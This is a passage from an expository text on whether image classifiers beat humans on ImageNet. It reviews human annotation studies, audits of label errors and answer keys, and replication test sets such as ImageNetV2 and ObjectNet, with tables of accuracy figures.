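About five images had wrong official labels, which added about the same number of errors for the human annotator as for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet also did worse than the human on extreme close-ups, rotated pictures, collages, and pictures where reading the text helps, such as one of a plain container with "face powder" written on it.

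Karpathy made 46 of his 76 mistakes because he did not know the breed or species or forgot that the category existed, so most of his mistakes had little to do with vision. When a colleague points out a forgotten category, it is usually obvious that it fits. The sample pictures misled him in a few cases. For example, if all 13 pictures of a kelpie show a black dog, an annotator may rule out a brown one.

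GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds but missed objects that Karpathy found easy, such as sunglasses worn by a standing person, an ant on the stem of a flower, and a quill in someone's hand. People recognise the quill even when only a few feathers are visible, because they can work out what a person holding feathers that way is probably doing. None of Karpathy's errors were due to an object being small or thin.

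Without the 46 mistakes that came from confusing breeds or forgetting categories, 30 would remain, an error rate of 2%. Karpathy guessed that a group of dedicated experts might get down to 3%, and called 2% an optimistic lower bound. Russakovsky and colleagues likewise expected that practice would prevent most of the forgetting and that specialists would avoid most of the confusion between breeds. They thought some of the machine's faults, such as its trouble with filters and rotated pictures, would be fairly easy to fix, but that its errors on drawings and statues would be harder.

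### Five labellers and a single guess

Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison with more people and much more preparation, in a project that ran from November 2018 to January 2020. The five labellers, A to E, were five of the paper's six authors. They chose only one category per photograph, and the team scored them by multi-label accuracy, which counts a choice as correct if it matches any of the photograph's correct labels.

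They designed the training to address the weaknesses found in 2014. They built a tool for searching the category list or exploring it as a graph, so that labellers would be less likely to forget categories. They gave themselves 100 training pictures per category instead of 13. To help labellers distinguish breeds and species, they made drills on single groups, such as terriers, monkeys, or marmots and beavers, with immediate feedback on each answer. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar categories apart, and had a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience check some of the hardest dogs. The practice set had 3,000 photographs, six times as many as Karpathy's.

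The test had 2,000 photographs, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, mixed at random. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected ImageNetV2 as a second test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The median time per photograph was 26 seconds, but some took up to 40 minutes. The median labeller needed 36 hours in all, or just over a minute per photograph.

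The table shows accuracy in percent. The object columns cover only the 590 categories that are not living things. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer version of the 2015 contest winner. The best network, FixRes, was first trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

| | All, ImageNet | All, ImageNetV2 | Objects, ImageNet | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
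| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original ImageNet photographs, the best network of 2020 scored higher than labellers A and B and lower than C, D and E. Labeller E's lead over the network was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037), and some of it is probably luck because E was the best of the five, so the result can fairly be read as a tie.

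Shankar and colleagues put their labellers 3 to 9 points ahead of the level that networks had reached in early 2015, when researchers first claimed superhuman accuracy. But their labellers were better prepared than those in Karpathy's test, and neither the labellers nor the networks were allowed five guesses this time. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the gap.

All five labellers beat the best network on objects. Since about 59% of the photographs show objects, the table also implies that the labellers averaged about 90% on the 410 animal categories, while the best network scored about 96%. Labeller A, the weakest, scored roughly 85% on animals, slightly below ResNet-50. Dogs account for much of this gap. Without the 118 categories the team counted as dogs, the labellers gained 1.9 points on average and the best network gained about half a point.

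All five labellers mislabelled the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks that the team tested mislabelled the same 27 photographs, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two photographs were on both lists, and both showed dogs. Some of the dogs' breeds may be impossible to identify from a photograph. The official dog labels are mostly accurate because they derive from descriptions on the photo site Flickr, which the owners often wrote. An owner may know that a puppy's parents were both Norfolk terriers even if nobody could tell from the photograph.

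The labellers also seemed to spend longer on the photographs they were likely to get wrong. The median time of the five was a minute or less for about three-quarters of the ImageNet photographs. On these, every labeller scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, and the best network scored 96.2%. The network did better only on the remaining quarter, where the published figures imply that the labellers averaged about 83% and the network about 93%.

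On ImageNetV2, each of the five labellers scored within a point of their ImageNet score, while ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points and the best network 5.9. The labellers had not practised on any ImageNetV2 pictures. On object classes alone, the gap between the best labeller and the best network was 4 points on ImageNet and 11 on ImageNetV2. The abstract on the conference's page gives the second gap as 10 points, but the labeller scored 99.8% and the network 89.1%, a gap of 10.7.

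### How far to trust the 2020 comparison

The labellers had a stake in the result because they were testing their own suspicion that claims of superhuman accuracy were too generous to machines. They spent weeks on a dull task that would be hard to hire strangers to do as carefully. Shankar and colleagues say that they could not easily find outsiders willing to learn 1,000 categories. The labellers' scores are probably better than an ordinary person would achieve, even with training.

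Labellers A, B and C might also have remembered some answers, because they had earlier judged which labels were correct for about 40,000 photographs, including all the test photographs. The team had them stay away from the data for six months and added D and E, who had never seen the test photographs. Memory doesn't seem to have mattered much, since D and E both scored above the best network, though D by only 0.2 points, and A scored lowest of all.

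The answer key is a more serious concern. At first it held only labels that some network had proposed, so a person's correct answer could be missing from it. After the test, the labellers therefore reviewed the 2,000 photographs again, with their own answers included, and added labels to 531 of them. They could not look up what they had answered, and they mixed in networks' guesses at random, but the people who took the test still decided which answers were right.

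Later work suggests that trained people's judgments are less settled than an answer key implies, especially on difficult photographs. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object, but gave this up because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. In a case study in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators re-examined about 3,000 difficult photographs. For each one they saw several anonymous answers, including their team's earlier label and a guess by GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI. In about half the cases they accepted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or alongside the earlier label. In one group of 1,894 photographs, they found the team's earlier correction completely wrong about half the time. The rate of such errors on ordinary photographs must be far lower, because these were hard cases.

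Networks have also improved since 2020. According to *When does dough become a bagel?*, the best models of 2022 scored over 97% on multi-label accuracy, level with labeller E.

### How long people need to look

Karpathy and the five labellers could look at a photograph for as long as they liked. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to look. They used photographs of 50 kinds of household object, such as hammers, sandals and teddy bears. Half came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took in their own homes. The researchers cropped each photograph around the object and showed it for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled image followed immediately, to stop the viewer from processing the photograph further. The viewer then had unlimited time to pick one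 of the 50 names.

The flashes were too short for viewers to move their eyes to a second point in the photograph. The researchers collected 200,382 answers from 2,647 Mechanical Turk workers. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration. The researchers defined a photograph's minimum viewing time as the shortest duration at which most viewers named the object correctly.

Most photographs were easy for people to recognise, and the researchers estimate that these easy pictures account for nearly 90% of a network's score on ImageNet and ObjectNet. The networks did worse on pictures that people needed longer to recognise. The table shows accuracy in percent on the ImageNet photographs, grouped by minimum viewing time. The larger network is a ResNeXt-101 that was trained on far more data.

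| Minimum viewing time | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Larger network | 96.9 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 85.5 |

People in a laboratory were nearly always right when they had 10 seconds to look, even on the hardest pictures. However, the test used only 12 people and 200 photographs, so it included few hard pictures. Online workers given the same time scored about 10 points lower than the people in the laboratory, probably because they were distracted. At 17 milliseconds the online workers scored about twice as high, probably because slow home monitors kept the picture on screen for longer than intended.

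Mayo and colleagues' task was much easier than ImageNet in other ways. They chose 50 categories that were unlike one another, and viewers didn't have to find the object because the images were cropped. People with no training were almost never wrong when choosing among these 50 familiar things, while vision researchers had error rates of up to 15% on ImageNet's categories, even with five guesses and a shortened list.

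### What "human-level" can mean

In February 2015, after the first results below 5.1%, Karpathy added a note to his blog post: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People can lower their error rate by spending more effort and learning more, and he considered himself one point on that curve. So the year machines "passed people" on the contest's test depends on which point one chooses.

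| People | Top-5 error | Machines were below this by |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory members with little practice | up to 13–15% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Second annotator, 100 practice photographs | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Karpathy, 500 practice photographs | 5.1% | 2015 (4.94%, then 3.57%) |
| Group of dedicated experts, Karpathy's guess | 3% | 2017 (2.25%) |

The second row is effectively a tie, because 258 photographs are too few to distinguish 12.0% from 11.7%. The last row is a guess, since nobody in these experiments tested such a group. If the best labeller had only one answer per photograph and several weeks of preparation, the date would move to between 2020 and 2022.

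None of these people had prepared nearly as much as a network. A contest network trained on up to 1,300 labelled photographs of every category, while Karpathy had practised on one photograph for every two categories, though he already knew what objects such as quills are for. For animals, "human-level" on ImageNet mostly means the level of an amateur who has studied the breeds for a few weeks, and a specialist would set a higher standard. For household objects, the standard could be set by almost any attentive adult who knows which names are on the list and has a few seconds to look.

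## How many of the remaining errors lie in the labels?

The contest organisers checked their labels and measured a precision of 99.7%. Later audits found that between 6% and 20% of the labels in the validation set are wrong, depending on who checked them and what counted as wrong. The best programs now miss the official label on about 9% of the validation photographs, so wrong labels could account for a large part of their apparent error.

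### Four ways a label can fail

In the simplest case, the label names the wrong object. Beyer and colleagues show a necklace labelled "chain", a wallet labelled "purse" and a water bottle labelled "water jug". More often, as in the desk scenes, the label names one object and leaves out others that are just as prominent.

Some categories mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook". "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are also separate categories. WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024) that this meaning got lost during collection and that both categories contain sunglasses. Tsipras and colleagues found that even the best networks did no better than chance at telling the most confusable pairs apart.

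Lastly, a photograph may show nothing on the list. The category "tiger cat" has this problem and two of the others. It should contain domestic cats with striped coats, but most people would also call these tabbies, and "tabby" is a separate category. It also contains many tigers, which have their own category, and some small wild cats from Central and South America, which have none. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the training photographs labelled "tiger cat". It classified 57% of them as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats.

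Some photographs have two official labels, because the organisers removed duplicates within each category but not across categories. The training set includes 797 of the validation photographs, and *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that every one has a different label there. A network that memorises its training photographs will be marked wrong on these. The large network in that study matched the official validation label on 42.5% of them, although reviewers accepted 93.4% of its answers.

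### The relabellings of 2020

Beyer and colleagues built their answer key from labels suggested by networks. They began with 19 networks and kept six, whose combined suggestions covered 97% of the labels that five experts had chosen for 256 trial photographs. Where all six agreed with the official label, the team kept it without human review. For the other 24,889 photographs, five crowd workers answered yes, no or maybe to each suggested label, and a statistical model gave more weight to workers who seemed to make fewer mistakes. For animals, the official label counted as a sixth vote because it often came from expert websites. This process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs.

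The official labels score 90.0% when marked against this key as if they were a program's guesses. Two Google networks from 2019 scored about 90.5%, so by this measure their labels were slightly more accurate than ImageNet's.

Recent progress also looked smaller on the new labels. Each additional point of accuracy on the official labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. About half of each recent gain therefore came from something other than naming the objects better.

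Tsipras and colleagues asked crowd workers whether they accepted the networks' guesses for 10,000 photographs, including guesses that counted as errors. The workers accepted the best networks' guesses almost as often as the official labels. This reflects well on the networks, but it also means that untrained people can no longer judge whether a newer network is better. When workers chose the main object from a short list that included the official label, they picked that label for only about 80% of the photographs, partly because they could not tell dog breeds apart.

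### Using an algorithm to find the errors

Checking every label by hand is expensive. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had an algorithm choose which ones to check. The method, called confident learning, uses a network's probabilities to estimate how often each category's photographs carry another category's label. This gives an estimated number of wrong labels. It then ranks the photographs by the margin

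$$p(\text{official label}) - \max_{j \,\neq\, \text{official}} p(j)$$

and flags the lowest ones until it reaches that number. For instance, if a network gives 5% to the official label "purse" and 80% to "wallet", the margin is −75 points and the photograph is near the top of the list.

On the validation set, the algorithm flagged 5,440 photographs. Five crowd workers looked at each one and said whether it showed the official label, the network's alternative, both or neither. For 2,916 photographs, or 5.83% of the set, fewer than three of the five chose the official label alone:

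| What the workers decided | Photographs |
|---|---|
| The network's alternative is right | 1,428 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |
| Both labels fit | 597 |
| Neither label fits | 293 |

The 5.83% figure leaves out errors the algorithm missed. To estimate those, experts reviewed a sample of flagged and unflagged photographs, spending 67 seconds on each label, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds. They found problems with 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the set was unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true rate was closer to 20%.

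That figure includes photographs that both labels fit, where the official label is incomplete rather than wrong. Without those photographs, the experts' percentages imply a rate of about 9%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 networks on the whole validation set. On the 1,428 photographs where the alternative label suggested by a ResNet-50 was right, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the systematic errors in the labels. But the choice of photographs probably explains some of the reversal. The algorithm used the ResNet-50 to flag them as well as to suggest labels, and ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, is likely to make similar predictions.

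### 676 mistakes, one by one

In 2022 a team at Google examined every mistake that a network with 3 billion parameters made on 20,000 validation photographs. The network had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. When the team scored its answers against the labels that Shankar and colleagues drew up in 2020, its multi-label accuracy was 96.3%, with 676 mistakes.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, a panel of five of the researchers judged the network's answers for 221 of the 676 photographs. No earlier network had given these answers, so nobody had judged them before. The panellists judged each answer separately, then discussed every case on which they disagreed. Sometimes one person had noticed something the other four had missed. In one photograph, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures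 of its taxis and found the same model with the same style of number plate.

The panel decided that in 140 of the 221 cases the network was right or the official label was wrong. It then reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes in detail and dropped another 158, some because the 2020 reviewers had overlooked an object. In all, it dropped 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, which left 378 and raised the network's accuracy to 97.9%.

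The panel sorted the 378 remaining mistakes into four types:

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confused two similar categories | 64.0% | "sundial" for a wall clock |
| Named a category similar to an object that is not on the list | 14.3% | "hamster" for a chinchilla |
| Named something absent that the setting suggests | 13.8% | "desktop computer" for a desk with only a mouse and monitor |
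| Missed an unusual example of a category | 7.9% | "hamper" for a stove |

The first two types, which the panel called fine-grained, make up 78% of the mistakes. The mistakes were spread across many categories, so cleaning up a few would not help much. The most frequent confusions, such as American chameleon with green lizard, occurred only five times each.

The panel also rated how serious each mistake was. A major mistake would be obvious to a person who knows the categories, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two breeds of large white dog, the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, is minor. About 41% of the mistakes were major, 155 in all, or less than 1% of the 20,000 photographs.

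The team repeated the review with a second model, Greedy Soups, whose top-1 accuracy was 90.9%. Of its 198 answers that nobody had reviewed, 92 turned out to be right or to involve a faulty label. After the review, its accuracy was 98.6%, with 249 mistakes, 36% of them major. On ImageNetV2, the second test set, the panel checked a random 100 of the first network's apparent mistakes and dropped 47.

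This kind of review takes too long to repeat for every new model, so a team at ETH Zurich wrote a program that sorts mistakes into similar types. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* reports the results for 962 models. Labels missing from the official key explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. The share of errors that the program could not explain, which the team considered severe, fell quickly as accuracy rose.

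### The 68 photographs

The Google team collected the photographs behind the worst remaining mistakes in a small test set called ImageNet-M, for "major". They started with the 155 photographs on which the first network had made a major mistake and tested three more strong models on them, each trained differently. They kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake. They also labelled these photographs as completely as they could, so that future models would not lose points for correct answers missing from the labels.

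The first network scores 0 out of 68 because the team built the set from its mistakes. The other three models used to choose the photographs got 9, 19 and 24 right. The best model not used in the selection, a version of Google's CoCa with a top-1 accuracy of 91.0%, got 42. Most older networks got between 10 and 25, including AlexNet from 2012, which is far worse on the full validation set. The photographs are especially hard for the models of 2022, and older networks make many of their mistakes on other photographs.

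A person who knows the categories should get nearly all 68 images right, so the set is good evidence that strong models still made plain mistakes. It is too small to rank them, because a model that gets 42 of the 68 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 73%.

### Auditors who disagree

By 2024 several teams had corrected parts of the validation set. Kisel and colleagues combined the corrections and found that more than one team had reviewed 57.2% of the photographs. The teams agreed on the labels for only 33% of the full validation set, and the official label was right for nearly 94% of those photographs. Each team had interpreted unclear categories in its own way, and Kisel and colleagues conclude that nobody can label such a category consistently without first defining it.

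After a partial relabelling of 625 categories, Volkov and colleagues, from the same group in Prague, published new labels for all 50,000 photographs in August 2026. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of similar categories. Before labelling, they studied the pictures in each category and wrote down what it contained in practice. For example, the category "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain heads of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn.

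By the new labels, about 12% of the official ones are wrong. The published counts break down as follows:

| What the photograph shows | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Only the category in the official label | 28,685 |
| That category and others | 15,279 |
| One other category | 2,763 |
| Several other categories | 1,387 |
| Nothing on the list | 1,886 |

The team had expected careful guidelines and good training to be enough to finish in one pass, but annotators kept raising questions that the guidelines did not answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team revised the rules, added tags for toys, drawings and reflections, and went back to photographs it had already labelled. A second pass was still under way at publication, though the team expected only small changes. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can label a set this size in one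 pass, because annotators discover the problems only by labelling.

Their labels may contain errors too. None of the annotators was a wildlife expert, and their tools showed them suggestions from other models, which may have influenced them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new labels with Beyer and colleagues' key on 48,912 photographs. The official label is wrong according to both for 3,008 photographs (6%), so those labels are almost certainly wrong. It is wrong according to only one of the two for another 6,850 (14%).

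### Hard photographs or wrong labels

Researchers often make a harder test by keeping the photographs that current models get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when the photograph's label is wrong, no matter how good the model is. Guo, a researcher at Meta, measured how much this matters by running 66 classifiers on the validation set and checking the results against Volkov and colleagues' labels.

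All 66 classifiers got 1,892 photographs wrong. Among those with a settled new label, 61% had a wrong official label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. The reason is a difference in survival rates. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of photographs that every classifier misses, and $c$ the share of the wrongly labelled photographs that every classifier misses. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

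$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\pi$ is 11.1%, $f$ is about 3.75% and $c$ is about 21%, which gives roughly 61%. Only about 1.6% of the correctly labelled photographs end up in the "hard" set, so a wrong label makes a photograph about 13 times as likely to be there.

A further 26% of these photographs were correctly labelled but showed several objects. Only 11%, or 204 photographs, showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers identified. When Guo also required the label to match those of Beyer and colleagues, 41 photographs remained.

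Label errors have affected published tests. ImageNet-Hard contains photographs that the model CLIP could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, seems to have fewer wrong labels. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, judged 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. The estimate is rough because the annotator marked many photographs as unclear.

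Wrong labels account for a larger share of the mistakes of better models, 18% for AlexNet and 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. But some correctly labelled photographs really are hard. Guo took the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept the 444 that, according to both relabellings, show only the labelled object. On these, 36 other models averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

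### Why a score near the ceiling stops ranking models

If 12% of the official labels are wrong, a program that gave only correct answers could match at most 88% of them. Volkov and colleagues' counts of labels per photograph imply that a program that recognised every object, but picked one at random when a photograph showed several, would score about 70%. The best classifiers score 91%, which is higher than both figures.

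They can do this because, as with the "desktop computer" photographs, they have learned ImageNet's labelling habits. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02, the strongest classifier Volkov and colleagues tested, gives the official label for about 75% of the 1,886 photographs that the annotators judged to show nothing on the list. The chat model GPT-5.4, which did not learn mainly from ImageNet's labels, does so for about 40%. GPT-5.4 is less likely to reproduce ImageNet's habits, so its 40% suggests that the annotators were too strict about some of these photographs. The rest of EVA-02's 75% probably comes largely from having learned how ImageNet uses its category names.

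One point on the validation set is 500 photographs. About 6,000 photographs have wrong labels, and for another 15,000 the official label is one of several possible choices. A model can therefore gain a point by recognising more objects or by predicting the labels' quirks, and the score does not show which. The classifier EfficientNetV2 leads SigLIP 2, a Google model that matches images to text, by 0.3 points on the official labels but trails it by 0.8 on the new ones. The new labels raised EVA-02's accuracy by only 0.05 points, while three chat models gained between 5 and 6.

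### Audits that begin with the models' answers

Most of these audits asked people to judge labels that models had suggested, which tends to favour the models in two ways. A review of a model's mistakes can only raise its score. The Google panel could reclassify any of the 676 mistakes as correct, but it did not check the roughly 19,300 answers already marked correct. Errors that all the models share also go undetected. For the 25,111 photographs where their six networks agreed with the official label, Beyer and colleagues kept that label without checking it, and the Google team say they never reviewed a photograph if every model gave the same wrong label as ImageNet.

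Volkov and colleagues scored the same models against several sets of labels, which shows roughly how much the choice of labels matters. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Answer key | Photographs in the key | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 50,000 | 90.7 | 71.3 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 84.7 | 73.9 |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 91.4 | 77.5 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 96.3 | 78.2 |
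| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 91.4 | 77.6 |

The sets of labels cover different photographs, but EVA-02's score on the official labels is nearly the same on each group of photographs. On Shankar and colleagues' 20,000 photographs, EVA-02 drops from 96.3% to 91.2% when Volkov and colleagues' labels replace the 2020 ones. Some of that drop may come from errors in the new labels, because the annotators were not experts on dogs or wildlife and may have rejected correct labels. Even so, the accuracies of 98% and 99% in the Google study all depend on the most generous set of labels in the table.

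### What becomes of the claim to have beaten people

The audits cannot be used to rescore the 2015 result, because they all used the validation set, while Karpathy and the networks of that year labelled the contest's test photographs, whose correct labels are secret. The audits can be used to rescore the 2020 comparison, in which the best human labeller, E, matched the best network.

The Google team regraded labeller E's answers with their corrected key. E's accuracy rose only from 97.3% to 97.4%, partly because the labellers had already reviewed their own answers in 2020. Greedy Soups scored 98.6% on the same 1,000 photographs, making about 14 mistakes to E's 26. Nearly all of the difference comes from animals, where E made about 19 mistakes and the model about 7. On objects, E made about 6 and the model about 7.

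## Do the scores hold on new photographs?

These audits all examined photographs that researchers had used for years to choose between networks. Even with perfect labels, the networks could therefore score lower on new photographs.

### A second test set by the old recipe

To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched Flickr, the source of much of ImageNet, and considered only photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals, because things like mobile phones had changed since. Mechanical Turk workers saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that belonged to a given category, following instructions modelled on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it.

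Workers also judged some of the old validation photographs, without knowing which were old, so the team could match the two sets. If 40% of the old goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish photographs came from that range. The researchers then removed wrong photographs by hand. The finished set had 10,000 photographs, ten per category.

Nearly every program lost between 11 and 14 points of top-1 accuracy. The table shows some of them, in percent.

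| Program | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best tested | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the contest. Chance cannot explain drops this large, because it moves a score on 10,000 photographs by about one point at most.

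Tuning to the old test set was the obvious suspect. If it were the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. They lost slightly less than the older ones. The results lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

The formula predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%. Each point gained on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new photographs. The ranking also barely changed. PNASNet fell from first to third, while ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet 64th. Recht and colleagues cannot rule out a kind of overfitting that affects every network by the same amount, but the progress from AlexNet to PNASNet was clearly real.

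The researchers suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder to classify than the originals, so they made two easier versions of the test set to measure how much the choice of photographs affected the scores.

| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every photograph | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
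| The ten most often selected per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet the average score varied by 14 points across them. That is about the gap between the weakest and the strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet.

### How noisy votes let harder photographs in

The matched set has a slightly higher selection frequency than the old one (0.73 against 0.71), so it should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how clear a photograph is, and photographs with the same estimate differ in actual clarity, on average, depending on their source.

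A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose there are two kinds of photograph. Nine in ten workers accept a clear one, and one in two accepts an unclear one. ImageNet has already been through a filter, so 80% of its photographs are clear, but only 30% of the fresh Flickr candidates are. Ten workers vote on each picture. A clear photograph gets exactly seven votes with probability $120 \times 0.9^7 \times 0.1^3 = 5.7\%$, and an unclear one with probability $120 \times 0.5^{10} = 11.7\%$. The share of clear photographs among those with seven votes is then

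$$\text{ImageNet: } \frac{0.8 \times 5.7}{0.8 \times 5.7 + 0.2 \times 11.7} = 66\% \qquad \text{Flickr: } \frac{0.3 \times 5.7}{0.3 \times 5.7 + 0.7 \times 11.7} = 17\%$$

The same calculation for other numbers of votes gives:

| Votes out of 10 | Clear, among ImageNet photographs | Clear, among Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 9 | 99% | 94% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |
| 7 | 66% | 17% |
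| 6 | 18% | 2% |

If researchers replace every ImageNet photograph with a Flickr one that got the same number of votes, only 69% of the new set is clear, compared with 80% of the original set. A network that recognises 85% of clear photographs and 45% of unclear ones therefore scores 77.0% on the original set and 72.7% on the new one. A new round of voting would show that the new set is less clear, because workers would accept 82% of the original photographs on average and only 78% of the new ones.

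Engstrom and colleagues work out a version in which acceptance rates vary continuously. With $n$ voters per picture, the new set behaves as if a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ came from photographs like ImageNet's and the rest from unfiltered Flickr. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the acceptance rates of Flickr photographs are spread. In their illustration both are 2, so the unfiltered share is 29% with ten voters and 9% with 40.

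They then held the fresh vote, with 40 workers per photograph. Workers selected the old photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, so the new set was harder. Reweighting the new photographs to match the old ones on these better votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two statistical methods for removing the remaining noise gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 points, the latter with a margin of 1.5 points either way.

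The exact figure depends on the statistical model, but the mechanism is well supported. When the team repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data with five voters instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts. The correction also lowers the slope of the line from about 1.1 to about 1.0, so a one-point gain on ImageNet still corresponded to a gain of about one point on new photographs.

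Selection bias accounts for most of the drop, but the drop still partly reflects a weakness in the networks. The five trained labellers of 2020 scored about the same on both sets, so the photographs included because of this bias were harder for networks but hardly any harder for careful people.

### ObjectNet and its critics

ImageNetV2 stays as close to ImageNet as possible. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead tried to avoid the habits of people who post photographs online, who tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a dining room. They hired 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which object to photograph, in which room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), from which of three camera angles and in which of 50 rotations. The app picked the combinations at random, so the setting and pose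 no longer indicated what the object was.

The team collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000. It discarded 23% because workers who did not own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The set covers 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better than older ones, but the gap stayed large.

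Barbu and colleagues kept the photographs easy in other respects, with the object near the centre and rarely covered. They published no training set, and the licence forbids using the pictures to adjust a model. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide so that people can recognise it if they find it in a training collection. The team also lists limits. The set contains only household objects that a person can lift and turn safely, and workers were more likely to hold some objects in their hands than others.

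The main criticism came from Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object up close, whereas ObjectNet's often show a cluttered room, so a network may be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture. Borji drew boxes around the target objects in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared categories and ran networks on the cropped objects. This recovered about 10 to 15 points of the published loss in accuracy. Using the same code for whole and cropped pictures, Borji found a gain of 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

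Borji also found many photographs that people struggle to recognise, some of which may not belong in a fair test. But the networks still scored far below their ImageNet results after cropping, and Borji still considers ObjectNet a challenging test. The cropped results also slightly overstate the networks' ability, because a person had already found the object for them. The drop of 40 to 45 points is best read as the combined effect of clutter, odd poses and odd places.

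Three other test sets also reuse ImageNet's categories:

- ImageNet-A contains web photographs from 200 categories that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
- ImageNet-R contains art, patterns and other renditions of objects from 200 categories.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects.

### Accuracy on a line

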